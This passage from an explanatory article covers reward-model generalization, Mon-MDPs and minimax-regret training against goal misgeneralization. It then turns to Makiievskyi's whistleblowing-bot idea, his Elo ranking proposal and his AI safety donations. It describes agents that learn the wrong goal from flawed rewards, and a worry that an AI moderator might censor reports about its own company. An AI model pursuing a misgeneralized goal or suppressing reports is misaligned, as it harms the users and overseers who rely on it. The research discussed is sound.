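*Rewarding DINO* (2026), a robotics study, found a larger drop. Its generalization experiments tested, for example, whether a reward model that had seen a robot open a drawer could also judge how well it closed one. The share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 0.93 to 0.51. Most of the drop came from recordings of random movement, where the true reward is almost always zero but the model still predicts varying amounts, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting correlations. On expert recordings, a measure of agreement between the predicted and true orderings fell only from 0.94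 to 0.72.

CoinRun is an extreme case of the same problem because at most one frame per run earns a reward. If the 2020 team calculated their correlations frame by frame, the result for this game depended on how the reward model scored one frame compared with hundreds that earned nothing, and this way of measuring may have caused some of the "mess".

There is also evidence that learned rewards can carry over to new situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested a reward model and a policy together in a simulated house where a robot waters plants. The robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only in some situations. The reward model learns from the rewards the robot sees and predicts the rest. In some versions of the house, this produced near-optimal policies,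 while treating unseen rewards as zero could lead to worse ones. In other versions, the reward model applied what it had learned to cases where it didn't hold.

Their remedy is to train several reward models and have the policy maximize the average of the lowest few reward estimates. When the estimates differ in an unfamiliar situation, the agent acts cautiously. These reward models learned from true rewards for single steps, as Michaud's did, so their success fits the 2020 team's finding that better labels helped, but it does not show that rankings of whole games would have been enough.

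For goal misgeneralization, the most developed remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose a perfect run is worth 1, a failed run 0, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 less than the best possible score. If training stops within 0.01 of that score, it may produce this mouse, which could then fail in nearly every maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

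Their alternative relies on regret, the gap between what a policy earns on a level and what the best policy would earn there:

regret = best possible reward − reward earned

An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimize this worst-case regret. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 wherever it misses the cheese, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within a small amount ε of the best worst-case regret, the policy falls short by at most ε on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, policies trained with existing methods based on this idea were more robust than policies trained on randomly chosen levels. The methods still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal, because they did not always find the policy the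 theorem describes.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels the adversary picks. A reward model like those from the 2020 project would not meet this condition. If the model had learned to reward reaching the corner, the regret would be zero for a mouse that went there, and the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cheese.

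## Makiievskyi's proposals and donations since 2020

Makiievskyi's public record on AI safety after the camp consists of donations made under his own name on Manifund and proposals posted by Mckiev, a forum account that is probably his. Two more details suggest that the account is his. Mckiev wrote about using the most popular Russian-speaking poker forum, which would suit a player from Ukraine. Mckiev also promised a donation to Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and Makiievskyi's Manifund page shows $200 going to Lightcone in the second half of 2024. Neither page connects the two names.

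### Anonymous reports from inside a company

Mckiev's most developed proposal would let employees report unsafe practices anonymously. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a common illustration, a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the friend could only guess, and would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. In Mckiev's proposal, the writer would prove that they work at a certain company without revealing which employee they are.

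In an early note, he imagined an AI company publishing a list of employees, each linked to a cryptographic key. An employee could prove ownership of one of the keys without revealing which one. This version depends on the company's cooperation, and a company with something to hide has little reason to publish the list.

His later post, "Whistleblowing Twitter Bot", avoids the problem by using something employees already have. (It mentions Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, so it dates from July 2024 or later.) A company's mail server normally adds a digital signature to each email it sends, and anyone can check the signature against a key that the company publishes. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

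1. The employee loads an existing work email, including its signature, into a program on their own computer.
2. The program produces a proof that the employee has an email signed by the company's server for one of its addresses. The proof reveals neither the address nor the text.
3. The employee sends the proof to the bot with a message.
4. The bot checks the proof against the company's key and posts the message as coming from someone at that company.

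Mckiev also suggested other entry requirements, such as a LinkedIn account or a forum account of a certain age.

Working tools of this kind already existed, but few people used them. He thought that an employee with something serious to report might not know about them and probably wouldn't trust them. People trust a password manager because millions of others use it without any reported breaches, and few of them check the code. So he wanted a bot that people would use for ordinary company gossip long before anyone needed it for a safety warning. Heavy use would also protect users, because an employer who discovered that an employee had used the bot would learn very little if hundreds of others used it for gossip.

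One reader asked whether employers could detect that someone had verified a work email with the tool, and thought OpenAI might look for this and then pressure or fire the employee. Mckiev replied that an offline tool can make the proof from the full text of an email, so "No new emails need to be exchanged". This removes the most obvious trace, a verification message in a work inbox, but copying an email out of a company account may still leave a record in the company's logs. The proof also can't hide the identity of someone who reports a fact that only a few people knew.

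Other readers raised problems that cryptography doesn't solve. Disgruntled workers could leak trade secrets, and a separate bot for each company might never find an audience. The proof shows that the writer had a company email, but not that the report is true. One reader warned that if a language model moderated the posts, OpenAI's model might block a report about OpenAI. Mckiev answered that he could unblock posts by hand and keep an uncensored log on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The log is the better safeguard, because unblocking by hand requires users to trust him.

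The post asked for feedback and for people interested in building the bot, so it describes an idea rather than a working service.

### Helping donors choose projects

Mckiev's ideas about funding start from how hard it is to judge projects. In September 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on risks from AI and pandemics, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) reported making about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, but said they were now so short of money that they were holding applications they would previously have funded. Mckiev asked them to publish the applications they would support if they had the money, ideally with the evaluators' scores.

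Caleb Parikh, one of the managers, asked whether donors needed to know who the applicants were or only what kinds of projects were waiting. Mckiev wanted real projects that donors could fund directly. He wrote that the sites Manifund and the Nonlinear Network already collected applications, but that evaluating them was still hard and an endorsement from the fund would be a strong signal.

It might have been a weaker signal than he hoped. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said in the same discussion that most applications got an evaluation from one manager and a quick check from the chair. That is still more scrutiny than most donors can give. The stronger objection is that a low published score could hurt applicants' chances with other funders. When someone asked about particular organizations, Linch doubted that discussing potential grantees in public was wise. Publishing only the applications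 whose authors agreed would address much of this objection.

The Long-Term Future Fund has instead published invented examples in *The grant decision boundary*, which lists projects the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, with details changed to protect the applicants. Donors can see what kind of work more money would support, but they can't fund a specific project from the list.

Mckiev also suggested ranking projects by repeatedly asking people which of two is better and turning their answers into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. He argued that this takes much less time than estimating how far each project would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe.

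Elo ratings predict how often A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

This is the same formula that reward learning uses for preferences, on a different scale. If project A has a rating of 1,600 and project B has 1,400, people should choose A about 76% of the time. Each answer then adjusts the ratings. With a typical maximum adjustment of 32 points, A gains about 8 points if the next person chooses it and loses about 24 if they choose B.

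As with learned rewards, only the differences between ratings matter, so the ratings can rank A above B without showing whether either is worth funding. A large difference in ratings doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in value, because if everyone agrees that A is slightly better, A will win every comparison and its rating will keep rising.

The charity evaluator Founders Pledge has built a similar system, described in *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, so the method is practical enough for an organization to adopt. But people's comparisons may not be reliable. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents. Their results varied widely, even when the same person answered similar questions posed in different ways. They had to estimate relative values,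 which is harder than picking the better of two documents, so simple choices might be more consistent. If the evaluators disagree about what makes a project valuable, though, an Elo rating will only average their conflicting judgments.

### Donations to AI safety projects

Manifund shows roughly how long ago each donation was made, not its date, so the timing below is approximate. The five donations total $232,600.

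| Project | Amount | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 10th edition | $2,600 | Winter 2024–25 |
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | $20,000 | First half of 2025 |
| *Making God*, a documentary | $150,000 | May or June 2025 |
| AI safety videos by content creators | $20,000 | Mid-2025 |
| AI Safety Camp, 12th edition | $40,000 | February 2026 |

His earlier AI safety donations on Manifund were much smaller. In 2023 they included $1,000 for the independent researcher Joseph Bloom and $5,000 for a series of research hackathons. In 2024 he gave about $7,000 toward a series of videos and podcasts explaining AI alignment.

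*Making God* is a feature-length film about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its executive producer, Connor Axiotes, explained in *'Making God'* that the film is for people who know little about AI and that he hoped to sell it to a major streaming service. When Makiievskyi asked how much the film had raised from public and private donors and how much more it needed, Axiotes answered that it had about $140,000. He needed roughly another $150,000 to finish the main filming and $351,000 for editing, music and other work afterward.

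Makiievskyi's donation matches the estimate for filming, but he didn't say in his comment what the money was for or why he supported the film. The donation made up about three quarters of the $198,624 the project had raised on Manifund by then.

Later in 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about an AI bill, criticized the film's budget in a comment on Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*. He estimated a total cost of at least $730,000, which by his reading of a survey of 74 British documentary makers put the film in about the top tenth by budget. He questioned the spending on stock footage and outside studios, and asked whether investors would share in the proceeds of a sale while donors got nothing. He also doubted that interviews with people who had already appeared on many podcasts would make an original film. He still wanted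 the project to succeed and thought the work was useful.

By March 2026 the film had raised or secured about $1.6 million, of which Makiievskyi's contribution was a little over 9%. Its makers credited their early Manifund donors with getting it started. In July 2026 Axiotes announced that the film was fully financed and that he expected to finish editing by the end of the year, so its effect on the public is still unknown.

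The $20,000 for content creators went to the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French organization that advises YouTubers on videos about AI risks. In its proposal, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, CeSIA asked for $18,000 to employ someone for three months, or $36,000 for six. After the appeal closed without raising any money, Makiievskyi commented that he would fund it and asked CeSIA to reopen it if it was still relevant. He gave no reason for his support in this comment either.

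CeSIA had advised on two videos. It spent about 20 hours on one by the French YouTuber Ego, which got more than 4 million views, and about 10 hours on the other, which got 25,000. For six months of work, CeSIA estimated a 50% chance of more than 2 million views and a 10% chance of more than 10 million. It put the cost at about one cent per view, using an average of 3 to 4 million views that includes the chance of a very popular video. At the median of 2 million, the cost would be nearly two cents per view. Two videos with such different results are weak evidence for either figure.

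*Making God* would cost more per viewer. The producers' cautious projection is 8 million viewers, which would bring $1.6 million to 20 cents each. Their optimistic projection of 25 million would bring it to about six cents. Both projections assume that a large streaming service buys the film. A feature film may affect its audience more than a short video does, so a lower cost per view doesn't necessarily make the short video a better purchase.

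Donations of this size matter to AI Safety Camp partly because private donors have become important to it. The 10th edition raised $65,500 on Manifund and $7,500 from other private donors. It also received $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on long-term risks, but did not receive a main grant from the fund.

For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said it could not continue without private donors. With $15,000, the organizers could support ten projects but not run a full program. A full program with 25 projects would take $40,000, and $300,000 would also pay for participants' stipends. Makiievskyi gave $20,000, which was enough by itself for the smallest option and half the cost of a full program.

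His $40,000 donation for the 12th edition was nearly a third of the $126,000 that AI Safety Camp wanted for basic costs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $90,000 still available. His donation could have brought in another $40,000 if he sent a receipt and the fund accepted it.

Makiievskyi may have donated because he had taken part in the camp, but he doesn't appear to have explained these donations publicly. Other donors were divided. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a small amount to the 11th edition. He was puzzled that other funders weren't more enthusiastic, but had reservations about the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI development. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth edition, thought the usual funders had repeatedly underestimated the camp and that its results were very good for its small budgets.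 The organizers counted 43 jobs in AI safety among former participants and 10 organizations founded by them, but it's unclear how much of this would have happened without the camp.

The camp's 2020 edition brought Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick together. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the camp for years, ranked it as one of the two weakest editions, because COVID had forced a quick move online and there was little money. Chris Leong, another participant that year, remembered it as immensely valuable for the chance to discuss AI safety with knowledgeable people.
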